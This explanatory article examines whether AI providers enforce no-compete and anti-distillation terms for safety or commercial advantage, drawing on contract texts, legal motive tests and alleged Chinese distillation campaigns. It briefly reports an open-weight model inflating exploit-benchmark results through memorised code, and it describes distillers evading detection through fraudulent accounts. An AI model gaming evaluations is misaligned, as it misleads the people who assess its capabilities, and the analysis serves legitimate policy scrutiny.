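# Whether AI companies enforce their usage terms for safety or for competitive advantage

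## What the usage terms forbid and how providers enforce them

Companies that sell access to their AI models set contractual rules for using them, and they ban accounts, block requests and end contracts with customers they no longer want to serve. In August 2026, for example, after SpaceX, which sells the competing model Grok, bought the programming software maker Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. People disagree about whether such decisions protect the public from dangerous uses of AI or protect the company from competitors, and a company can have both reasons for a single decision.

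A provider is a company that develops a model and sells access to it. Its usage terms are all the contractual rules on using its models: the standard terms of service, the usage policy, and any contract it negotiates with a particular customer. Individuals mostly use a chat application under consumer terms. Businesses mostly send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API), under separate business terms.

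### Harm rules and no-compete clauses

A harm rule forbids a dangerous or abusive use, such as help with weapons, no matter who the customer is. Most harm rules are in a separate policy that the main contract incorporates. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for business customers of the model Claude, incorporates a usage policy. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) refers developers to a prohibited use policy and adds some harm rules. For example, developers may not use Gemini models in clinical practice or try to bypass the filters that block harmful content.

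A no-compete clause forbids using a model or its outputs to build competing models or products, so whether a customer breaches it depends partly on the customer's business and plans. If a university and a rival laboratory sent Claude the same ten thousand programming questions, and only the laboratory planned to train a competing model on the answers, only the laboratory would be in breach.

Four large American providers restrict what customers may build or train, though their wording differs noticeably. OpenAI replaced the business agreement it issued in May 2025 with one in force since January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in such terms. Its consumer terms took effect the same month. The developer of Grok, formerly xAI, now contracts as SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), and its *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers date from October.

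| Usage terms | What the customer may not do | Scope | Exceptions in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer, January 2026 | use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | competing models | none |
| OpenAI, business, May 2025 | use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | competing models | certain in-house classifiers; fine-tuning of OpenAI's own models |
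| Anthropic, business | use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | any competing product, service or model | what Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google, Gemini API, March 2026 | use the services "to develop models that compete with the Services" | competing models | none |
| SpaceXSI, business, October 2026 | use output to train "any foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" | any AI system, competing or not | what the customer's order form permits |

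Anthropic's clause restricts ordinary business the most. It forbids building a competing product even if the customer trains no model, and it leaves "competing" undefined. Claude writes code, drafts documents and answers questions, so read literally, the clause would apply to many software companies that merely build on it. It is also unclear whether the exception for approved uses applies to the whole clause or only to reselling, which the same sentence forbids. OpenAI's restriction is much narrower. That clause alone would allow a company to run a rival chat application on OpenAI's models, provided it trained no competing model on the output.

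The training clause in SpaceXSI's terms applies whether or not the customer is building a competing product. A hospital that used Grok's answers to train a small program for sorting its own mail would need permission in its order form, the document that records the purchase. OpenAI's 2025 agreement would have allowed that program, as long as the hospital did not distribute it. An earlier business edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* barred customers from using the service to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with" it without approval. SpaceXSI's terms also incorporate an acceptable use policy, which can add further limits.

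The drafting of these terms is only weak evidence of motive. Anthropic places its no-compete clause under the heading "Trust and Safety; Restrictions", but the same contract says that headings are for convenience and don't affect interpretation. OpenAI's 2025 agreement defines "Abusive Customer Content" as inputs or outputs that violate its list of restrictions, which includes both breaking the law and training a competing model. Lawyers may have grouped these restrictions together just for tidiness. Companies that sell harmless software also forbid customers to build competitors with it, so a no-compete clause needs no safety rationale. None of this shows why a provider invokes the clause in a given case.

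Regional limits don't fit well into either family. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer access only in countries on their own lists. Sanctions law explains part of this, but OpenAI's 2025 agreement covers embargoed countries and its list of supported countries in separate clauses. A provider can therefore exclude a country it could legally serve, for reasons of security, cost or competition.

### How distillation works

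No-compete clauses matter most for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) describes the stronger model as a teacher and the new one as a student that learns from the teacher's responses.

The developer of the student begins with a large set of prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as programming tasks or mathematics problems. It sends them to the teacher through the API and stores the answers. It then discards bad examples, for instance code that fails to run, and trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompt and answer. Training works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the stored answer to a prompt x consists of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the training program adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

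L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)],

where p is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. The developer never needs to see the teacher's parameters or code.

Transcripts of reasoning are more useful for distillation than bare answers. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, and for a hard mathematics problem the working may run to thousands of tokens while the answer is a single number. A full transcript then contributes thousands of terms to L, compared with one or two for a bare answer, and these terms train the student in which case to try, how to check a result, and when to drop an approach. The developer can also compare the final number with a known solution and keep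 only the transcripts that reach it. A provider that wants to hinder distillation can hide the working or show only a summary, but this also makes it harder for honest customers to check the answer.

Providers distil their own models too, to make smaller versions that cost less to run. They have better material than outsiders because they hold the teacher's parameters and can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. They also decide whether to release the student and with what safeguards, which are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. A rival that distils without permission makes those choices itself. If it publishes the result as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, nobody can recall the copies.

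OpenAI's 2025 agreement makes an exception for customers who use output to fine-tune models that OpenAI offers for that purpose. The new model stays within OpenAI's service, where OpenAI can apply its safeguards and keep charging for use, so the exception fits a safety motive and a commercial one equally well.

Unauthorised distillation is distillation of a provider's model against its usage terms. Providers call it illicit distillation or a distillation attack. Karim reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of it, using millions of queries. A provider cannot easily recognise it from a single request, because a request for a sorting algorithm looks the same whether the sender wants to use the code or train a model on it. The volume and pattern of requests across accounts are better evidence of the sender's purpose, but still indirect.

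### Means of enforcement

The bluntest way for providers to enforce their terms is to suspend or ban an account. Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes or determines" that the customer has violated the usage policy, the regional limits or the no-compete clause, or if serving the customer would become illegal or materially more expensive. OpenAI's 2025 agreement likewise allows suspension for any violation, and for a "Security Emergency", which covers a credible risk of harm but also legal liability for OpenAI. Because providers can suspend an account for requesting help with a weapon or for training a rival model, a suspension alone doesn't show which kind of rule the provider was enforcing.

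Regional blocks refuse service to whole countries before any misuse occurs. Anthropic supports its blocks by requiring customers to cooperate when it asks them to verify their identity. These checks can help enforce both rules against harm and no-compete clauses, because an account under a false name is useful to criminals and competitors alike.

A classifier is a program that scores a single request or answer for signs of a forbidden use. The provider can then refuse the request or use a fallback, which means answering with a less capable model than the one the user chose. Classifiers are narrower than bans because the rest of the customer's work can continue, but they also stop legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. SpaceXSI reserves the right to slow down or block particular inputs and outputs without notice, at its sole discretion, whenever it reasonably believes that a customer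 has broken its rules.

A provider can also withhold a model or offer it only to vetted customers, and it hardly needs a contractual power to do so. OpenAI's 2025 agreement covers the services that OpenAI makes available to the customer, so the customer has no evident claim to a model that OpenAI withholds.

Finally, a provider can end the contract. Anthropic and SpaceXSI may do so on thirty days' notice without alleging any breach. OpenAI's 2025 agreement protects the customer more, letting either side terminate if the other goes out of business or commits a material breach and fails to cure it within thirty days. Custom contracts can change all of these terms, and under OpenAI's agreement the order form prevails over the standard text. A custom contract may also include a change-of-control clause, which lets one side leave when a new owner buys the other. The standard texts cover only the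 related matter of transferring the contract. OpenAI lets either side transfer it to a successor that takes over substantially all of that side's business, while Anthropic requires a customer to get Anthropic's written consent.

The provider makes all these decisions itself, at least initially. A customer who objects must first try to settle the matter informally, then take it to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Anthropic and OpenAI both rule out class actions, so customers with the same complaint cannot bring it as a group. The standard of proof for a suspension is the provider's own reasonable belief. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but it commits to describing the breach only when it terminates the contract for breach. A provider can also end the contract for convenience, which requires no reason.

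Outsiders see even less of this enforcement and depend largely on what providers announce and customers disclose. OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbids either side to make any public statement about the relationship without the other's written permission, which could discourage a customer who has lost access from complaining in public. Providers' own records are also incomplete. Google keeps paying customers' prompts and answers for a limited time, and only to detect violations of its prohibited use policy and to make disclosures the law requires. That wording makes it doubtful that Google may search the same text for breaches of the no-compete clause in its API terms, although it also collects token counts, device identifiers and network addresses, which could show an unusual pattern of use. SpaceXSI offers businesses an option under which it deletes inputs and outputs within an hour and keeps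 no log of them, even for safety purposes, so an auditor who later wanted to check whether a ban was justified would have no conversations to read.

### The legal standing of the terms

Providers rely on contracts because other branches of law apply poorly to distillation. Copyright requires a human author, as a US appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the Supreme Court let that ruling stand in March 2026. Karim concludes that training on AI-generated outputs infringes no copyright under traditional doctrine, since the outputs are not copyrightable. A provider that overcame this obstacle would still face *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a federal court in California held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use. Anthropic would find it awkward to argue against that ruling, which favoured its own training.

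Trade secret law is hard to use against distillers because providers sell their outputs, which are therefore hard to call secret, to anyone who pays. Aishwarya Tiwari, a law student who has surveyed these doctrines, thinks *Compulife v. Newman* might help providers. The defendants in that case had a hacker scrape 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and an appeals court accepted that using a bot to take more public data than would otherwise be feasible could be improper. Tiwari doubts that this reasoning applies to a distiller who pays for an account and has express permission to send queries. The federal law against computer intrusion is also hard to apply, because a customer with a valid account has authority to use the system. That defense is weaker if the distiller opened accounts under false names or from a country the provider does not serve.

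A direct customer who breaks a no-compete clause breaches the contract, but the contract binds only those who accept it. A developer who buys stored outputs from a data broker, or finds them on the open internet, has promised the provider nothing. Providers try to narrow this gap through their customers. Anthropic forbids customers to support a third party's attempt to build a competitor, and SpaceXSI requires its customers to impose equally protective terms on their own users. These duties give the provider a claim against the customer who passed the outputs on, but that claim is of limited use once the third party has trained its model.

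It is also uncertain whether courts would enforce the clauses against direct customers. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, observed that the companies had so far made no effort to enforce their restrictions on use. One obstacle to enforcement is preemption, under which federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that would recreate control over material copyright leaves free. The providers' claims rest on state law. Preemption covers facts even though nobody can copyright them, and Henderson and Lemley see reason to think it would also cover machine-written text. No court had directly decided the point when they wrote.

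The remedies are also modest. Anthropic's standard contract limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and excludes lost profits, with no exception for a breach of the no-compete clause. Read literally, this means a developer who spent $1 million on Claude to train a rival model would owe at most about $1 million in damages, however much the model earned. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts its cap for wilful misconduct, so damages could be higher. Both companies can still seek an injunction, a court order to stop. Cutting off access needs no court and takes effect at once, which probably partly explains why it is the usual remedy.

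Two bills in Congress would add a remedy outside contract law. Tiwari lists the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee has approved, and the BLADE Act, introduced in the Senate in August 2026. Both apply only to foreign adversaries and foreign entities of concern. They would not cover an American company that trained on another American company's outputs, so the provider would have only its usage terms to rely on.

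## What it means for enforcement to serve safety or advantage

A provider can often end a contract without giving a reason, so people who object to its decisions mostly argue about why it acted. "It was done for safety" can mean that concern about danger motivated the decision, that the decision made someone safer, that the provider gave danger as its reason, or that the danger justified the decision. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

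### Motive, effect, stated reason and justification

The motive for a decision is the set of reasons that moved the people who made it. Four of the nine justices gave a usable definition in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a case about sex discrimination. Under that definition, a reason was a motive if the decision-makers would have listed it in a truthful answer when asked for their reasons at the moment of the decision. The effect of a decision is what it changes, here the level of danger and the state of competition. The stated reason is what the provider tells the customer or the public. A reason justifies a decision if it is good enough to support it, whether or not anyone acted on that reason.

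Philosophers separate motive from justification in much the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The prospect of less child obesity counts in favour of the tax, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, an AI provider might ban a programming startup for winning away its customers, without knowing that one of the startup's employees has been using the account to write ransomware. The ban would reduce danger even though the provider's motive was selfish.

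A ban sincerely meant for safety can also do nothing except shut out a rival. Suppose a provider's security staff notice that a small drug-discovery company has asked a long run of questions about toxic compounds, fear that someone there is making a poison, and cut the company off. The company was actually screening medicines for side effects, and it sells a product that competes with one of the provider's own. The staff truthfully gave safety as their reason, but the ban only removed a competitor.

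Whether that ban was justified depends on whether we consider all the facts or only those the provider could see. The encyclopedia discusses the philosopher Judith Thomson's case of a person whose flipping a light switch at home will, by an unforeseeable coincidence, badly burn a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person ought not to flip the switch, but given what they know, they may. Likewise, the provider had no good reason to ban the drug company given all the facts, but it may have acted reasonably on what its staff could see.

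A reason can be true and sincere but still too weak to outweigh the reasons against acting. If one person at a hospital asks a model how to make an explosive, the provider has a reason to block that person, but hardly enough reason to cut off the whole hospital.

### Pretext and mixed motive

A pretext is a stated reason that did not motivate the decision, even if the reason is true. If a provider bans a rival and then searches the account's history until it finds a broken harm rule to cite, the breach is real and might have justified the ban, but it played no part in the decision. The four justices in *Price Waterhouse* said an employer could not defend a decision by citing a sufficient reason that had not motivated it at the time, because showing that a decision would have been justified doesn't show that the employer would have made it.

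A provider can also cite a commercial rule as a pretext when its real motive is safety. For example, a provider that suspects a customer of building tools for cyberattacks might cite the no-compete clause to avoid revealing how it detects attackers.

An enforcement decision has a mixed motive when both safety and commercial reasons influenced it. Belton's *Mixed-motive Cases in Employment Discrimination Law Revisited* distinguishes mixed-motive cases, in which the evidence supports both a lawful and an unlawful motive, from pretext cases, in which the question is which one of the two motivated the decision.

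*Price Waterhouse* was a case of mixed motives, which a search for a single true reason would have missed. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. The trial judge found that the firm's complaints about her treatment of staff were genuine, but also that sex stereotypes had shaped some partners' comments, including one that advised "a course at charm school".

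The case also helps in judging a company's motive when many people contribute to one decision. The firm argued that some of the comments came from outside the decision-making chain. The justices answered that the board had relied heavily on partners' comments, so the motives behind those comments mattered. By the same reasoning, a ban that a provider's security team recommended purely for safety would still have a mixed motive if the executive who approved it had also relied on a sales manager's note about the customer's new product.

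A provider can have a commercial interest in enforcing its terms without enforcing them for that reason. The encyclopedia's example is someone who vacuums early in the morning, knowing that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. That person might act on both reasons or only one. Similarly, a provider gains something from almost any restriction on a rival, so showing that it gained doesn't establish its motive.

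The employment cases differ from this dispute because the law forbids employers to base decisions on sex but mostly leaves companies free to act on commercial interest. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns that providers may degrade or deny service to rivals, and says US antitrust law is unlikely to address this. A competitive motive is therefore not wrongful in itself. Critics object mainly when a provider claims credit for protecting the public when it was protecting its sales.

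### The but-for test

One way to find out what a motive contributed to a decision is to ask whether the decision would have happened without the fact that gave rise to the motive. If it would not have, that fact is a but-for cause of the decision. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court majority described this method as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

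When a provider has acted against a customer that is both dangerous and a competitor, the method involves asking two questions. Would the provider have acted if the customer had been just as dangerous but not a competitor? Would it have acted if the customer had been just as strong a competitor but not dangerous?

| Acts against an equally dangerous non-competitor? | Acts against an equally strong but harmless competitor? | What made the difference |
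|---|---|---|
| yes | no | danger |
| no | yes | competition |
| no | no | danger and competition together |
| yes | yes | neither one by itself |

If a provider would have acted on the danger alone, competition may still have been among its reasons, but it didn't change the decision. US law treats this situation differently depending on the claim. An employee alleging discrimination need only show that race or sex was "a motivating factor". But in a 2013 case, the U.S. Supreme Court required employees who allege retaliation for complaining about discrimination to show but-for causation, meaning that the employer would not have acted without the retaliatory motive. For AI providers, if any competitive motive is enough for a charge of self-interest, most restrictions on rivals will probably qualify. A but-for standard would clear every provider that would have acted on the danger alone.

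Both motives were necessary if the provider would not have acted without the danger and would not have acted without the competition. The *Bostock* majority observed that events often have several but-for causes, as when running a red light is only one of the causes of an accident. The provider can then truthfully say that the danger was necessary to its decision, and a critic can truthfully say the same of the competition.

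Two yes answers don't show what caused the decision. Either motive may have been enough alone, so removing one leaves the decision unchanged, and the test identifies neither as a cause. The justices in *Price Waterhouse* compared this to two physical forces pushing an object, each strong enough to move it alone, and thought it absurd to conclude that nothing caused the movement. We would also expect two yes answers if the provider acted for another reason, such as an unpaid bill.

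The same motives can lead a provider to different enforcement decisions, depending on how much revenue a restriction would lose. Suppose a provider's managers would give up $6 million a year in revenue to remove a danger and another $6 million to weaken a rival. They would restrict a customer that pays $10 million a year only if it were both dangerous and a rival, but either reason would be enough to restrict one that pays $5 million. This is a simplification, because it assumes that reasons combine by addition, which some philosophers deny.

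Legal scholars have criticised the test for related reasons. *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* calls it often inadequate in discrimination cases because most involve at least two possible factors. Verstein (2018), in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence*, goes further, considering its widespread acceptance the law's most important failure in handling mixed motives.

It can also be unclear which comparison to imagine. Krishnamurthi, in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, points out that the *Bostock* majority changed both sex and sexual orientation when it compared Gerald Bostock, a gay man, with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would presumably have kept. Comparing him with a woman attracted to women would keep the orientation the same, but the employer might have fired her too.

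The same difficulty arises with AI laboratories, because the powerful model that makes a laboratory dangerous may also make it a competitor. We could imagine the laboratory without the competition by supposing that it builds no such model, which also removes the danger, or that it builds the same model for a government and never sells it. Krishnamurthi and Mitchell Berman propose that when changing one fact forces a change in others, the facts known to have been among the actor's reasons should stay fixed. This rule is sensible in court, where the parties may agree on the employer's reason, but it helps less here because people dispute whether the danger was among the provider's reasons. The government laboratory is still the better comparison, since it removes the competition and leaves the danger, but few real customers resemble it.

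### Rival and non-rival, dangerous and harmless

Nobody can rerun a decision with one fact changed, so the practical alternative is to compare how a provider treats different customers. Customers fall into four groups, depending on whether they compete with the provider and whether they are dangerous.

| | Rival | Not a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | A laboratory that will distil the model and publish a copy without safeguards. *Both motives favour restriction.* | A group seeking help to make a pathogen. *Only a safety motive favours restriction.* |
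| **Harmless** | A startup whose bookkeeping program competes with the provider's. *Only a competitive motive favours restriction.* | A bakery that uses the model to answer its mail. *Neither motive favours restriction.* |

A provider that cares only about safety restricts everyone dangerous (the top row), and one that cares only about competition restricts every rival (the left column). A provider with both motives restricts everyone except the bakery if either motive is enough for it to act, and only the dangerous rival if it needs both.

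All four kinds of provider restrict the dangerous rival, so the restriction doesn't help an observer tell which kind a provider is. If an observer initially considers a pure safety motive and a pure competitive motive equally likely, and expects either to lead to restriction nine times in ten, the odds are still even after a restriction. Yet people argue mostly about such restrictions. For instance, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation, it alleged both a possible loss of competitive advantage and a threat to national security, according to MLex's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI startups of illicit distillation* (2026). Only a failure to restrict a known dangerous rival would be informative, because it would count against both motives.

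An observer can learn much more about a provider's motives from how it treats harmless rivals. If a safety-minded provider would mistakenly restrict a harmless rival one time in ten, and a provider seeking competitive advantage would do so eight times in ten, a restriction moves even odds to eight to one in favour of a competitive motive. *AI Neutrality* (2026) raises the possibility that a dominant provider could throttle such a customer instead of cutting it off, which would be harder to detect. An observer who looked only for bans would then miss some restrictions and judge the provider too favourably.

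Dangerous customers that do not compete with the provider are useful for the opposite reason, because restricting them gives it no advantage over a rival. A provider that restricts them consistently does not have a purely competitive motive. Leaving them alone counts against a safety motive only if the provider knew of the danger, since a provider that overlooked a careful criminal may just have poor detection.

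The comparison can separate safety from competition as a motive, but even consistent restriction in this group doesn't show that a provider cares about safety for its own sake. A provider may ban would-be poisoners because a poisoning would bring lawsuits and drive away customers. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a merchant who charges a child the same price as anyone else. Kant says this honesty isn't enough to show that the merchant acts from principle, because his own advantage required it. Stronger evidence would be a provider paying to prevent a danger that nobody could trace back to it.

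### Hard cases

A provider that bans harmless rivals may be acting only for safety. Suppose it believes that one of ten rivals buying large volumes of output plans to release an unsafe copy of its model, and it bans all ten because it can't tell which. Banning the nine harmless rivals looks like strong evidence of a competitive motive, but how the provider treats other customers under similar uncertainty is a better guide. If it applies the same rule to large customers that don't compete with it, and gives all of them a way to prove their purpose, the safety explanation is much more plausible. If it bans on suspicion only when the suspect is a rival, competition is probably part of the reason.

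Suppose next that a provider wants to get rid of a harmless-looking rival but fears the publicity. It waits until one of the rival's employees asks a forbidden question about explosives, then bans the whole company for breaking a harm rule. The provider would not have imposed the ban without the dangerous question, so the danger is a but-for cause, but it mattered to the provider only as an excuse. The but-for test would wrongly classify the decision as a mixed motive, because the test depends on whether the danger made a difference and not on how. The definition from *Price Waterhouse* works better here, because truthful managers would not have listed the explosives among their reasons for wanting the rival gone.

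The hardest case is a provider that sincerely believes its own lead keeps the world safe. Its managers reason that someone will soon build very powerful AI, that whoever is ahead can take the time to be careful, and that they are more careful than their rivals. To them, anything that helps a close rival catch up is dangerous, even if the rival never breaks a harm rule, so protecting their advantage becomes their safety plan. The second but-for question, whether they would have acted against an equally strong competitor that posed no danger, almost never applies, because they consider any close rival dangerous.

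This provider would restrict its close rivals just as a purely selfish one would, but the two should treat other cases differently. If the belief guides the managers, they should leave the bookkeeping startup alone, since it doesn't threaten their lead in building powerful models. They should worry as much about a university that plans to give a comparable model away as about a company that plans to sell one. They should also be willing to give up profit to stay ahead. The most demanding test would be a rival that was clearly more careful than they were. Their argument would then be a reason to let the rival lead, so managers who still wanted to hold the rival back would be acting for some other reason.

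Self-interest can also influence managers before they make a decision, because those who own shares in the company have an obvious incentive to believe that its success is good for the world. The encyclopedia distinguishes the reasons for which people act from reasons that explain an action without having motivated it, and the shares could be a reason of the second kind. The managers would truthfully say that they acted for safety, so by the definition used here their motive is safety. Whether they are justified depends on whether their argument is correct. If they are wrong about being more careful than their rivals, they may, like the security staff who cut off the drug-discovery company, have sincerely shut out a competitor without making anyone safer.

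## Whether restricting distillation slows the spread of dangerous capabilities

Providers argue that blocking unauthorised distillation protects the public, because a rival that copies a powerful model may release the copy without the original's safeguards. This claim is about effects, so its truth doesn't depend on the provider's motive.

The argument has five premises:

1. Distillation passes dangerous capabilities from the teacher to the student.
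2. The student has weaker safeguards than the teacher.
3. Restrictions reduce how much distillers take.
4. Distillers cannot easily replace what they lose from other sources.
5. The delay is long enough for defenders to make use of it.

If any of these claims is false, restricting distillation does little for safety. If each is only partly true, each one reduces the benefit further. For example, a provider might block most extraction, but distillers could replace half of the lost data and finish a few weeks late.

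### What providers and officials have alleged

In a letter to the US House committee on competition with China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and said that Chinese companies reached its models through unauthorised resellers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes these passages. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Google complained the same day of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

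Anthropic gave a more detailed account on February 23 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and, according to Anthropic, write versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

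Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported came later. In a June 10 letter to senators and White House officials, it alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest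 distillation campaign yet against Claude* lists the targets as software engineering and agentic reasoning, which means planning and carrying out multi-step tasks.

On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the US government had information indicating that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop its new Kimi K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal distillation platform that switched rapidly between access methods to avoid detection.

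In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), might be a distillation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). On October 12, Anthropic accused Z.ai over the next version, GLM-5.3, but news accounts differ on how much it alleged. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* says Z.ai attempted to distil Claude while developing the model. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* says Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models, which would mean the attempt succeeded.

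Of the accused companies, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Moonshot had not publicly responded to Kratsios by July 23. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply on X from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who said that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in fifteen days. This is a good argument against Fable being the main source of K3's abilities, but it doesn't rule out a late contribution from Fable or a larger one from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of distilling.

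The Chinese government has called the American companies' claims groundless. In September it threatened countermeasures if the United States used those claims as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Outsiders can check very little of Anthropic's February post on distillation, which gives totals, targets and general methods of attribution but no logs or account records that would let anyone else repeat the attribution. The post also doesn't show how many of the exchanges the companies used for training. Anthropic has a sensible security reason for secrecy, since details of its detection methods would help distillers evade them, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on a company that competes with those it accuses.

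The models' answers provide some independent evidence. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. It doesn't show how Moonshot obtained that text, because people also post conversations with Claude on the open internet.

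### Whether distillation passes on dangerous capabilities

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated how much the February campaigns mattered. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens in the stage of training where a model learns to imitate example answers, so Lambert thought the two companies had enough to improve a model meaningfully. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

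He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. In his experience, a laboratory with no training method of its own for a skill can gain a great deal by copying, but outputs from a strong teacher model sometimes make the student model worse, and finding out which outputs help is itself a research problem. The best models also depend increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. A laboratory can't copy this part, because the student model has to make the attempts itself, and generating them takes most of the computing power.

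Anthropic's description of the campaigns partly answers this last point. The company says distillers also use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, though the student model must still train on them.

Kratsios's statement implies that distillation has a bigger effect than Lambert found in public evidence, at least for Kimi K3. The government may well have intelligence that Lambert lacks, but it hasn't published any that would show how much worse K3 would be without Claude's outputs. Even proof that Moonshot collected those outputs wouldn't show how much they improved the model.

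Researchers could measure the effect directly by training two copies of the same base model, only one of them with the teacher's outputs, and comparing the two on dangerous tasks. Anthropic is unusually well placed to do this because it has records of the exchanges and could use any open-weight model as the student. It reported no such comparison in its February post.

None of the skills on Anthropic's February list of distillation targets concerns weapons, but programming and tool use are relevant to cyberattacks. The public evidence therefore supports a worry about hacking much better than one about biological weapons, although better general reasoning could help with both.

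A provider's safeguards also limit what a distiller can copy. Anthropic gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. A distiller using false accounts on the public service would mostly collect Fable 5's ordinary programming answers. It would have to train its own model to write exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, largely by other means.

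Tests of Kimi K3 are consistent with this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test models. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. If Moonshot did distil Fable, it didn't obtain frontier hacking ability that way. But K3 still poses some risk, since it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

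GLM-5.3 is more worrying. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. On a separate set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 percent, while GLM-5.2 succeeded in none. CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by mid-September. Z.ai's own figures show a larger gap between GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, and Anthropic's newest restricted model, Mythos 5, which scored 78.0 percent.

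Benchmarks can exaggerate a model's hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular reviewed successful runs in which GLM-5.3 had found flaws planted in open-source code, and that code the model had memorised contributed to about 80 percent of them. But memorisation can't explain all of GLM-5.3's results. The model also completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and in Anthropic's tests it found previously unknown browser flaws and combined them into a working exploit.

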